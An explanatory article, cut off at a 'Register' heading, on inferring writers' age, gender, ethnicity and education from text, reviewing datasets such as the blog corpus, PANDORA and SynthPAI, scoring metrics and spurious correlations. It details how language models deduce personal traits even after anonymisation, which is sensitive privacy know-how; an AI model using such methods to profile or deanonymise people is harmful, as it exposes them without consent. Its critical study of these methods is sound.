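# Inferring Age, Ethnicity and Education from Text, and the Problem of Spurious Correlations

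## What it means to infer a writer's traits from text

Author profiling is the prediction of a writer's traits, such as age, gender, ethnicity or education, from their writing. Suppose someone on a web forum remembers watching the 1969 moon landing with their father, and says it is their only specific memory from being six. The comment contains no birth date, but a reader can work out that the writer was born in 1962 or 1963. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made up this comment, modelled on real Reddit posts, for *Beyond Memorization*, a study of how well large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) guess personal details. They considered it a fairly easy case and gave the writer's age as sixty, which was right in 2023.

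That guess comes from arithmetic on a stated fact. In another of their examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, used the topic to infer Melbourne, where drivers are known for the manoeuvre. Another comment, a rant about busybodies who begrudge national servicemen a seat, is full of the particles "la" and "leh", which are typical of Singaporean English. It also mentions hawker centres and Malaysia, but a good part of the evidence is the manner of writing. A single comment can combine several kinds of evidence. A Swiss writer states their age ("i am 23 now") and mentions an obligatory "RS" before university. RS is army recruit school, which Switzerland obliges only men to attend, so the writer is almost certainly male.

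These clues fail in different ways. A stated age is wrong if the writer is lying or joking. The term "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, but a visitor who has just rented a car there might use it too. Writing style misleads whenever someone writes unlike most of their group, which happens often because people change how they write several times a day.

People infer writers' traits for many reasons. *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, gives the examples of police who have an anonymous text and too few or too many suspects, and companies that want to know what kind of person likes their products. Social scientists use profiling to describe groups for which they have no census data. Auditors checking whether a system treats groups equally need to know who belongs to which group, and most collections of text don't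 record it. Platforms would like to tell children from adults. The accuracy needed depends on the use, since a wrong guess does far more harm in a police file than in a market survey.

### Style, content and register

Argamon and colleagues split the evidence into style (how someone writes) and content (what they write about). Style covers grammar, punctuation, formality and small words such as "the", "of" and "I" that appear whatever the subject. They trusted style more, warning that content words might be artefacts of one particular writing situation and make results look better than they would be elsewhere.

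The distinction between style and content is less clear in practice than in the definition. The content features were the thousand individual words that best separated the groups, so "lol", "haha" and "wanna" counted as content, though most people would call them style.

Register, the variety of language that a situation calls for, such as exam prose or a text to a friend, also complicates inference. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, collected three handwritten answers to a bonus question on a biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old called happiness a concept with many interpretations and said he was content with life and "unsure if I am happy". A 45-year-old wanted season tickets to the Vegas Golden Knights. Most of the six language models Lee tested attributed the teenager's answer to an adult. He probably wrote formally because he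 was a student writing for a teacher. Lee cites the linguist Jack Grieve, who argues that differences between authors owe more to register than to dialect. If Grieve is right, many apparent signs of age or schooling reflect what the person was doing at the time. Lee's three texts show that register can mislead a model, but they are too few to show how often.

### Whose word for it

A writer's actual trait is what the writer reports or what a record shows, while the perceived trait is what readers guess from the text. It is easy to confuse the two. The answer key for the Reddit study, for example, consists of perceived traits. Staab and colleagues read 520 profiles and recorded each person's age, education and other traits as best they could tell, with a certainty score for each entry. GPT-4 matched them on 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of (78.3% for age, 67.8% for education).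 These figures measure agreement with careful readers, so a model that repeated the readers' mistake about a person was scored as correct.

Ethnicity is harder still, because people disagree about what the trait is. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess singers' gender and ethnicity from song lyrics. They define ethnicity as a perceived cultural identity that shows in language, and exclude birthplace, race and descent. But their labels come from music databases, whose country and ethnicity tags they sorted into six world regions, so they test guesses about a perceived trait mostly against recorded ones. If a singer from London has Nigerian parents, a model could be marked wrong for guessing either Britain's region or Nigeria's.

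Race, sex and age are also protected attributes in many countries: the law restricts treating people differently because of them. Education usually isn't one.

### From word lengths to language models

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American physicist Thomas Corwin Mendenhall compared the lengths of words in Bacon, Shakespeare and Marlowe. He wanted to know which person wrote a text, and this long remained the main question of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Profiling is the attempt to infer what kind of person wrote a text, and it doesn't require a list of candidates.

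Its modern form owes most to Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and their collaborators, who in the early 2000s trained programs to tell men's writing from women's with about 80% accuracy in a collection of formal British texts. Then they turned to blogs. *The Blog Authorship Corpus* contains 681,288 posts, over 140 million words, by 19,320 people who were on blogger.com in August 2004 and had given their own age and gender. *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, by Schler, Koppel and colleagues, found clear differences in style and content between men and women and between age groups. The corpus has three age groups, 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47, each with equal numbers of male and female bloggers. Argamon and colleagues left out the ages in between because many blogs ran for years while their authors aged, and they admitted that the gaps might make the problem easier than it is in real life.

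PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, used the same three age groups in 2013 in its first public contest in profiling. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) asked teams to predict the age and gender of people writing on social media in English and Spanish, and the organisers planned to include chat lines by sexual predators posing as minors. *Overview of PAN 2023* (Bevendorff, Borrego-Obrador and colleagues, 2023) lists the later contests. The organisers closed the gaps between the age groups in 2014, added personality in 2015, and in 2016 had teams train on Twitter and test on blogs and other social media. The 2017 contest covered gender and language variety, and the 2018 contest covered gender again, this time with images. After that, the contests turned from writers' personal traits to their behaviour, with tasks on bots, spreaders of fake news, spreaders of hate speech, and cryptocurrency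 influencers. The five tasks in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) cover topics such as AI-generated text, watermarks and plagiarism, and none of them is profiling.

That list of profiling tasks includes gender repeatedly but not ethnicity or education. Gender appears so often partly because its labels are easy to get, so much of the general knowledge about misleading cues comes from studies of gender.

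Language models later outperformed specialized systems without being trained for the task. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 English tweets from the 2018 gender contest, and it correctly identified the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90.2%. The best system entered in the contest scored 82.21%. The comparison is rough because they had to use part of the contest's training data instead of its hidden test set, but eight points is a big gap when the top three entries finished within 1.2 points of each other.

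### Real, false and loaded correlations

A profiling program relies on correlations between features of text and traits of writers, and some of these correlations are more useful than others. The blog researchers, Argamon and colleagues, found a useless one when they tried to infer people's native language from English essays by university students from five countries. The words that distinguished the Spanish students included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle". Hardcastle is a family in Oliver Goldsmith's play *She Stoops to Conquer*, so a class in Spain had presumably been writing about English drama. The students hadn't chosen their topics freely, and the researchers concluded that differences of this kind were most likely artefacts of the assignment.

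The assignment here is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the trait and the text that makes them look directly connected. The model using content words classified 82.3% of the essays correctly, compared with 65.1% for the model using style, but much of that lead may come from the assignment.

Confounders also affect estimates of education. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) reports that a commercial tool rated the users in a collection of hateful posts as somewhat less educated than average, but adds that the cause may be spelling mistakes by people who were writing in a second language or didn't care about spelling. A tool that relies on spelling could therefore rate a doctor writing in her third language as poorly educated.

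In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that comes from chance or a third variable rather than a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the term in a causal sense. The most common meaning, found in 126 papers, was a correlation that doesn't hold on new data. In others, a correlation was considered spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, a human wouldn't use it, or it did harm.

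The second meaning is the more useful one for profiling. Under it, a spurious correlation is an association between a text feature and a trait that holds in one body of data but not when the setting changes. This definition recognizes that non-causal correlations can be good predictors. Bell and Wang give the example of bright nights and large tides, which can be used to predict each other because the moon drives both. They also point out that every correlation fails in some conceivable setting, so calling one spurious means little without specifying the change of setting. For example, the word "school" is a good marker of teenagers on blogs but useless on a forum for teachers.

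A socially loaded correlation, one that matches a stereotype or reflects social inequality, can be both real and objectionable. In the blog corpus, the words that best marked men included "software" and "game", and the words that best marked women included "cute", "boyfriend" and "mom". Those bloggers did write that way on average, but a program that relies on such words will tend to misclassify people who don't fit the stereotype, such as women who blog about software. Bell and Wang describe the same problem in systems that detect abusive comments. Minority groups attract a lot of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with it, and a system that learns this correlation ends up flagging the word "gay" in a harmless sentence.

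The link between "Hardcastle" and Spanish writers, by contrast, is false but harmless. No one has a prejudice linking Spaniards to Goldsmith, so the error only lowers accuracy. Treating spelling as a sign of education can be both false and loaded, which is the worst combination because it sounds like common sense to whoever reads the output. Testing on new data can expose a false correlation, but it can't settle whether a true one should be used.

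### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, means nothing until it is set beside the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common group. Teenagers make up 42.7% of the blog corpus, so a program that answers "teenager" every time scores 42.7%. The results of Argamon and colleagues look like this:

| Trait | Majority baseline | Style only | Content only | Both |
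|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |

The two figures in the last column are close, but the age result is better because it closes about 61% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with about 52% for gender. By the same reasoning, the best English result in PAN's first contest was respectable at only 38.9% accuracy, because the team had to get both age and gender right and the baseline was 16.5%. Two teams scored below the baseline.

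*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested whether models from three companies could infer authors' demographics from their posts. Two of the models mostly refused, guesses on six attributes were no better than the base rates, and the paper found little sign of real inference overall. GPT-4, by contrast, scored 85.5% on Reddit profiles in the study by Staab and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that Staab and colleagues drew their profiles from forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves, and could label a trait only where a human reader had found some clue to it. Their figure measures how often a model spots a clue that is there, and most posts by most people may not contain one.

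A program can also have high overall accuracy without identifying anyone in one of the groups. Only 15.5% of the bloggers were in the oldest group, so a program could miss all of them and still score 84.5%. Its recall for that group, the share of members it correctly identifies, would be zero. Lafargue and colleagues therefore also report recall for each group and how far the groups' figures lie from the average.

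When the guess is a number, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the guess and the truth. In *Too good to be true?* (2020), the best models missed writers' ages by an average of 9.11 years on ordinary writing and 10.01 years on abusive writing. Whether that is good depends on how spread out the ages are. If a group's ages run evenly from 20 to 60, guessing 40 for everyone, without reading any text, gives an average error of ten years.

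Finally, some systems give a probability with each guess, and a guess made at 55% should be judged differently from one made at 99%. The Brier score does this by averaging (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the thing turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 90% probability that a writer is under 18 scores 0.01 if that is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50% probability scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score therefore penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, which accuracy does not, but it also favors answers near 50% when the problem is hard. Bevendorff and colleagues used the score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, in a 2023 contest on whether two texts had the same author. The highest value in the table was 0.750, which is exactly what a system gets by answering 50% every time. Two entries reached it, both with almost no credit for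 correct decisions, and the overall winner had 0.746.

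## How classifiers and language models arrive at a prediction

Researchers commonly predict a writer's traits in one of two ways. They can train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on writing by thousands of people whose traits are known, or they can paste the writer's text into a language model and ask. Language models now do better on most tests, but classifiers are the place to start because researchers can see exactly why a classifier gave its answer.

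### Where the labels come from

To train a classifier, researchers first need to know the age, or whatever trait it will predict, of a few thousand writers. The most reliable way to find out is to ask them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also filled in a survey about themselves. But surveys cost money and most people don't want to give their private writing to a university, so most datasets rely on labels people have already given themselves.

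The simplest source of labels is a profile field, as in the blog corpus. Reddit users can put a short tag, called a flair, next to their name in each subreddit (a forum on one topic). For *PANDORA Talks* (2020), Gjurković, Karan and colleagues checked the flairs of about 10,000 users by hand and searched their comments for statements such as "I'm 18 years old". Their dataset, PANDORA, has 17.6 million comments, but an age for only 2,324 users, a gender for 3,084, and no labels for ethnicity or education. They found most of the users through forums about personality types, and 79% of those who gave a type were introverts, so the sample is unrepresentative even of Reddit users.

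Age labels also become outdated. If a user's flairs gave several ages, Gjurković and colleagues kept the latest, though the comments go back to 2015. Someone labeled 26 may have written half of their comments at 21. *SOBR* (Emmery, Miotto and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 235 million Reddit posts, avoids this by storing a year of birth, calculated by subtracting the stated age from the year of the post.

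Reddit users who tell a story often give their age and gender in brackets, as in "I (F34)", and a program can search for that pattern. Ordinary sentences are harder to search. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) describes a search for phrases such as "I am a woman", with special rules to exclude "I am a manager" (which contains "I am a man") and "I am a manly girl". The search found an age for only about 16% of the people in the dataset and a gender for about 42%. Emmery and colleagues abandoned ordinary sentences because of cases like "Sometimes I think I'm a girl", and kept only flairs and the bracketed form. Their method still includes people who lie, and it misses everyone who doesn't state their age in one of those two forms.

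The least reliable labels are those that researchers infer. A researcher might label everyone who posts in a forum for teenagers as a teenager, although parents and teachers post there too. Emmery and colleagues refused to label people's politics this way, because earlier research had found that political subreddits are more mixed than one would expect. Researchers may also infer education from occupation, for example by giving every nurse the usual schooling of nurses. A taxi driver with a doctorate would then be labelled with the usual schooling of taxi drivers, and a classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

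Some labels are themselves predicted by software. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of podcast transcripts, labels speakers' sex, age and accent using programs that guess these traits from the voice. Three people listened to 50 recordings per trait, and their majority judgment matched the software's on 98% of recordings for sex and 88% for accent, but only 64% for age. To have a gender for every PANDORA user, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) used the dataset's text-based predictions even for people who had stated their gender. It accurately refers to "female- and male-attributed users". But one of the topics it studies is gaming, and if the predictor tends to classify women who write about games as men, a comparison of men and women in gaming forums will partly reflect that bias.

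### Turning text into numbers

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe a text. The oldest method, which still works fairly well, is to count pieces of the text. Emmery and colleagues counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of three characters for one of their classifiers. "Homework", for example, contains the runs "hom", "ome", "mew" and so on. Counting these runs picks up spelling habits and word endings that counting whole words misses. They dropped any feature that appeared in fewer than three texts or in nearly all of them.

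They then adjusted the counts, because "the" occurs constantly and tells you very little. The usual adjustment multiplies a word's count by the logarithm of N/d, where N is the number of texts and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word found in 10 of them gets a multiplier of 4.6 and a word found in 900 of them gets 0.1. (Emmery and colleagues used a slightly smoothed version, and damped high counts so that a word used fifty times doesn't count fifty times as much.)

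A newer method uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, did this with over a million Reddit comments. A comment that mentions "homework" can get an embedding similar to that of one that mentions a "school assignment", whereas word counts treat the two terms as unrelated. But no single number in an embedding stands for "homework", so nobody can look up how much the word affected the prediction.

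The researcher also has to decide which texts to use for training and which for testing. Emmery and colleagues insist on splitting by author, so that all of one person's posts go into the same set. If a woman's posts appear in both sets, the classifier can learn to link details such as her cat's name to her age, and its test score can then overstate how well it infers the age of people it wasn't trained on.

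### How logistic regression weighs the features

Logistic regression is the standard simple classifier. It gives every feature a weight, adds everything up, and converts the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the value of a feature, each w is that feature's weight, and b is the intercept, the starting score before any words are counted. The second line converts z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. When z is 0, the probability is 0.5.

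Suppose a classifier predicts whether a writer is under 25. It has an intercept of −0.4 and knows only two words, "homework" with a weight of +1.2 and "mortgage" with a weight of −1.5. Each x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. (These weights are invented. A working classifier has thousands of them.)

| Words in the text | z | Probability of being under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.4 | 0.40 |
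| "homework" | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| "mortgage" | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Both | −0.7 | 0.33 |

A classifier gives a 15-year-old who complains about homework a score of 0.69 for being young. A 45-year-old who writes that her son won't do his homework gets the same score, because the classifier treats the two texts as identical. If she also mentions her mortgage, her score drops to 0.33 and she is classified correctly, but only because she happened to mention it.

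The weights come from training. One simple procedure starts with every weight at zero, goes through the labelled texts, and after each one adds a small multiple of (y − p)·x to each weight, where y is 1 if the writer really was under 25 and 0 if not. The mother's text has y = 0 and p = 0.69, so it pushes the weight of "homework" down by a multiple of 0.69. The teenager's text pushes it up by a multiple of 0.31. Training settles when the pushes cancel out, and at that point, among the training texts that contain "homework", the average predicted probability equals the share of writers who were under 25. (Most programs also penalise large weights, which makes this only approximately true.)

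A word's weight summarises who used the word in the training data but not why they used it, so a classifier can score well by relying on spurious correlations.

Adding up weights also means that "homework" counts the same whatever words surround it. Using word pairs helps a little, since "son's homework" could get its own negative weight if the training data included enough parents. But "the homework my youngest brought back" would need another pair, and pairs can't cover every phrasing.

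### How a language model does it

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Inferring what kind of person is writing makes this easier, since a retired nurse and a 15-year-old gamer will finish "I spent the weekend" differently. As a result, language models can profile people without being trained to do so. In their prompt, Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was an expert investigator, proposed a guessing game and included one author's dated comments. They asked it to reason step by step about the information and the language in the comments, then give its three best guesses for each trait. For education, it had to choose from six options, ranging from "No Highschool" to "PhD".

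A language model processes "homework" together with the words around it, so it can take "my son's homework" as a sign that the writer is a parent. It can also combine several facts. In one of the invented comments that Staab and colleagues published, a teacher says he began teaching a bit earlier than colleagues with a Magister, who now earn more than he does because of a fixed salary table. Inferring the correct answer, a bachelor's degree, requires knowing that a Magister is roughly a master's degree and that some school systems pay by qualification. A word-counting classifier would probably predict a master's because the comment contains "Magister".

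The model can also draw on rough associations between demographics, places and jobs. Staab and colleagues tested this without using any writing samples. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about immigrants in New York State from US census survey records, such as each person's location, income, citizenship and occupation. It then had to guess one of five missing facts, which included race and education. GPT-4 clearly beat the majority baseline on all five. On place of birth, income and gender, it nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. Some of what looks like inference from a person's writing may therefore be knowledge of what is typical for their job and neighbourhood.

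Language models can also generate explanations for their guesses when prompted. These explanations are often sensible, but they aren't a record of the computation and may include clues that didn't affect the answer.

### The Reddit profiles and their answer key

Most later work on inferring personal attributes with language models starts from the study by Staab and colleagues. Their 85.5% figure comes from PersonalReddit, a dataset of 5,814 comments written by 520 users from 2012 to early 2016. The study covered age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, but not ethnicity. The researchers labelled the data themselves to keep it away from contract workers, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in under half an hour, for about $20.

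The 85.5% covers only the 1,066 labels that the readers were at least "quite certain" of, about two of a possible eight per person. Of these, 120 were for age and 115 for education, so for each attribute the readers had no confident view of more than three quarters of the users. GPT-4's 78.3% on age therefore applies only to the minority of users whose age the readers felt confident in judging.

Other features of the labelling put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The readers could see which subreddit a comment came from and could search the web for hard cases, but GPT-4 could do neither. The readers needed the subreddit's name for 51 of the labels. Some labels must also be wrong. When a second reader went over a quarter of the data, the two agreed on 222 of the 246 labels they were both fairly sure of, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors were probably the readers'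 errors, though labels that two people agree on are also likely to be easier to infer.

The scoring was reasonably strict, but it counted an age guess as correct if it was within five years. It also counted a master's degree as "College Degree", so the 67.8% score on education doesn't show whether GPT-4 can tell a graduate from a postgraduate.

### Dating profiles: ethnicity and education

A 2024 experiment instead compared a model's predictions with what people had reported about themselves. The model, GPT-3.5, was already outdated. It read essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, about 300 words per person, with 300 people in most runs. Its accuracy was 82% on ethnicity (majority baseline 60%), 79% on education (baseline 56%) and 86% on gender (baseline 50%).

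The model did poorly on the other two traits, age and sexual orientation. It sorted people into those up to 30 and those over 30 with 66% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. But because it gave too much probability to its wrong answers, its Brier score was 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Using each age group's share of the sample as the prediction every time would have scored 0.50. On sexual orientation its accuracy was 67%, well below the baseline of 93%, because nearly everyone in the sample was straight and the model often classified straight people as not straight. When the researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often it had been right, the Brier scores for age, gender and orientation improved a lot and the accuracy hardly changed.

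The ethnicity figure deserves some care because there are few others. The researchers dropped people whose answers didn't fit the standard categories, such as "Asian Pacific/White/Other", so the model was not tested on people of mixed background, who are presumably the hardest to classify. They also left statements about ethnicity and education in the essays. In one published example, the writer mentions going to college in the Midwest, which makes their education rather easy to infer. People write dating profiles to describe themselves to strangers, so GPT-3.5 might do much worse on other text, such as restaurant reviews.

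### Synthetic users and real ones

Staab and colleagues didn't release PersonalReddit, because it describes real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 personal profiles, each covering the same eight attributes and describing how such a person would probably write. Language models then played these people and replied to one another in 103 discussion threads, producing 7,823 comments. Their instructions were to reflect their profiles strongly without stating the traits outright. A human reviewer checked the labels, and the researchers kept only the 1,110 labels that matched the underlying profiles.

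GPT-4 scored 76% on these synthetic users, around ten points lower than on PersonalReddit. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute this gap largely to real people often stating their age, income and location in a single post. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the synthetic users have written less than real Reddit users, and in much shorter posts.

The weakness of SynthPAI is that a language model wrote comments as, for example, a 60-year-old plumber, and a language model then had to infer the writer's traits from those comments. The second model can score well even if both models share the same caricature of plumbers. Yukhymenko and colleagues showed 40 people a mix of real and synthetic comments, and the participants told the two kinds apart only 51.9% of the time. The individual comments are therefore convincing, but this result doesn't show whether synthetic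 plumbers differ from synthetic professors in the way that real ones do, which is what matters for profiling.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested their system, GraphProfiler, on synthetic and real users with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GraphProfiler goes through a person's posts one at a time and builds a network of the things they mention, such as a part-time job or a university deadline, and the connections between them. It then searches the network separately for each trait and cites the posts it based its answer on. It scored 86.7% on SynthPAI and 84.6% on 208 real users from PANDORA. On PANDORA, the researchers tested only age (80.8%) and sex (88.5%).

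Staab and colleagues' simpler approach, which pastes all of a person's text into one prompt, scored 88.7% on SynthPAI. On the 143 PANDORA users that every method could handle, it beat the more elaborate GraphProfiler by 94.8% to 85.3%. However, it failed on seven people whose text was too long to fit, while GraphProfiler can handle any length and shows its evidence. All of these scores benefit from generous marking, because Khan and colleagues accepted a correct country where the label gave a city, and an age range that contained the true age. They report no majority baseline, and since the average age in PANDORA is about 26, it is hard to know how well a method would have scored on age by always guessing "in their twenties".

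The ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied are a harder test, because the labels come from a survey and cover everyone, including people who left no clues. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, delete messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had the same model guess users' traits. They report F1 scores rather than accuracy. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of guesses for a group that are right, as 2PR/(P + R). The model's average F1, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

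A conventional classifier trained on the same data scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. The language model did far better on country, but only 0.03 better on age despite having 70 billion parameters. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and many of its mistakes followed stereotypes.

Education appears only in a subgroup of 212 Indian users, where the model scored 0.78. The paper's main results don't include a baseline for this score. If 80% of those users were graduates, for example, always answering "graduate" would score 0.71.

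The scores in Agarwalla and Sayer's study of Reddit comments look lower, and need even more explanation. They used PANDORA with embeddings and simple classifiers, one subreddit at a time, and report "lift", the amount by which a classifier's F1 exceeds that of always guessing the most common group. The average lift was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for being from the US and 0.242 for being under 25. They averaged F1 over the groups without regard to size, so with two equal groups, always guessing one of them scores only 0.33. A coin toss scores 0.5, a lift of 0.17, so where the groups were balanced, a lift of 0.24 isn't far above chance. The averages also cover only combinations of subreddit and trait that had looked promising in earlier rounds. The highest lift was 0.443, for identifying under-25s in a subreddit about bipolar disorder, so there is some signal in places.

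| Test | Where the labels came from | Age | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4, Reddit | Human readers | 78.3% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3.5, dating profiles | Users' own profiles | 66% | 86% | 79% |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues, GPT-4, synthetic users | The profile behind each user | 69.4% | 92.8% | 73.0% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o, PANDORA | Flairs | 80.8% | 88.5% | – |
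| Zaman and Garimella, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT histories | Survey | 0.51 (F1) | 0.76 (F1) | 0.78 (F1, India only) |

The rows of this table can't be ranked against one another because "age" means within five years in the first row, over or under 30 in the second, and one of four brackets in the last.

### Stated facts or style

The cleanest way to separate what people say about themselves from how they write is to delete the stated facts and test what a model can still infer. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, which blanked out the places, dates, ages, numbers, organisations and job descriptions that it recognised. They had graded the difficulty of each label from 1 (obvious) to 5 (very hard). After anonymisation, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the obvious labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, of which there were few. Its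 accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

A large part of the easy success therefore came from reading what people had written. The text left after anonymisation can still contain clues other than style. For example, the anonymiser would remove "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", a local reference unrelated to how the person writes.

GraphProfiler cites the posts that support each prediction, typically about 3% of a person's posts for PANDORA users. When Khan and colleagues gave the model only those posts, it got the trait right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. (Sex was one of the two traits, so a score of 7.5% must mean that the model usually gave no answer.) Almost any handful of posts ought to show a person's style, so this gap suggests that the model relies mostly on particular things people mention. But people reveal the same thing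 in more than one post. Among users the model had originally got right, it was still right 73.3% of the time after the researchers deleted the cited posts and ran it again, compared with 88.3% after they deleted random posts.

Khan and colleagues had already removed direct statements of age and sex, as had Zaman and Garimella. But Zaman and Garimella's filter left many other clues in the text. It targeted people's descriptions of themselves, so a question about a local exam or bank would normally have passed. It also kept messages in their original language. The model did very well on Brazil (F1 of 0.89), and the researchers point out that Portuguese revealed where those users were from. Language is in that sense part of how people write, but recognizing it doesn't require a language model.

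Gender seems to remain more predictable than age when facts about the writer are removed from the text. In the dating-profile experiment, leaving out every profile that contained words revealing the writer's gender only reduced accuracy from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays about set topics, where people had less reason to talk about themselves. Emmery and colleagues removed the known self-reports from their Reddit data, along with posts from the subreddits that had supplied labels. Their best classifier then scored 0.825 on gender, above the majority baseline of 0.706, but 0.577 on age, below the baseline of 0.633. (They call these macro F1 scores, but the numbers are probably closer to plain accuracy, because always guessing the same one of two groups can't score above 0.5 on macro F1.) They hadn't tuned these classifiers, so a better one might have some success with age.

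Tsaprazlis and colleagues came closest to isolating manner of speaking from topic. They gave models two transcripts and asked how likely it was that the speakers shared a trait, sometimes taking both from the same podcast episode so that topic couldn't help. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common, so 0.5 is chance. On sex, GPT-5-mini got 0.377 when the episodes differed and 0.437 when they were the same. Embedding-based systems were close to chance throughout, and the language models were also near chance on age. These results are fairly discouraging for inferring traits from style, though the transcripts were short (about 200 words for the unknown speaker) and the age labels came from software that human listeners agreed with only 64% of the time.

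GraphProfiler, by contrast, reached 80.8% on age after direct statements were removed, most likely because its users had an average of 450 comments each. People who write that much mention things that hint at their age, such as exams, knee problems and children. In Zaman and Garimella's data, when the model reached a stable and correct guess about age, it typically needed 70% of a person's history, compared with 5% for gender and country.

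It is mostly unclear whether models can infer education and ethnicity without explicit statements. Zaman and Garimella's filter didn't target statements about schooling, so text such as "I'm doing my master's" could have contributed to their 0.78 for education. Their model predicted country, not ethnicity. The results that do exclude stated degrees, such as GPT-4's 73.0% on SynthPAI, come from synthetic people, whose writing reflects their education because a language model was instructed to make it do so.

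## How misleading correlations arise

Training gives a word a large weight when one group used it much more than another in the training data. The weight is useful on other writing only if the groups differ in the same way there. Often they don't, because the difference came from how the data was collected, what the writers were doing at the time, or chance.

### Topic

Topic is the best-known cause. Take an invented collection with equal numbers of younger and older writers, in which 80% of the younger ones mention college and 20% of the older ones do. A rule that labels everyone who mentions college as younger, and everyone else as older, is right about 80% of each group, so its accuracy is 80%. For two equal groups, the accuracy of any such one-word rule is

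accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a is the share of younger writers who use the word and b is the share of older writers who use it. Only the gap between a and b matters.

On a college football forum, younger and older writers might mention college equally often. The rule would then be 50% accurate, the same as a coin toss. On a forum where parents worry about tuition fees, perhaps 30% of younger and 70% of older writers mention college. The rule would then be 30% accurate, and the opposite rule would be 70% accurate.

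Logistic regression has the same problem. Trained on the first collection, it has an intercept of −1.39 and a weight of 2.77 for "college". It therefore gives a probability of 0.80 that a writer who mentions college is younger, and 0.20 for anyone else. It gives the same probabilities on the parents' forum, where only 30% of the people who mention college are younger.

| Setting | Younger writers who mention college | Older writers who mention college | Accuracy | Brier score |
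|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Football forum | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Parents' forum | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.46 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so on both forums the classifier does worse than a system that ignores the text.

In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) found errors of this sort in classifiers they trained to predict age and gender, using the blog corpus and data from PAN's 2013 contest. Topic alone predicted neither trait well, but the classifiers often made mistakes on topics that one group dominates. In the paper's example, a classifier may label a man who writes about shopping as a woman.

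Removing the obvious topic words doesn't remove topic. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) trained separate embeddings for younger and older Reddit users, split at age 30. For the younger users, the words closest to "health" included "regen" and "mana", terms from computer games. For the older users, they included "insurance" and "high-deductible". Both groups use the word "health", but a model that uses the surrounding words could learn that the gaming sense indicates a young writer, and would then misjudge the age of a 50-year-old gamer. Grammar can also reflect topic. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that men use more names of people, places and products than women, partly because some hobbies and careers involve a lot of names.

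Topic also misleads models that infer native language, which is sometimes the closest available stand-in for ethnicity. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) treats topic as a hidden confounder in this task and trains a model to ignore it. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) observes that most research on identifying authors treats topic as a problem for accuracy, not fairness. But topic also affects fairness, because the errors fall mostly on people whose interests are unusual for their group.

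### Register

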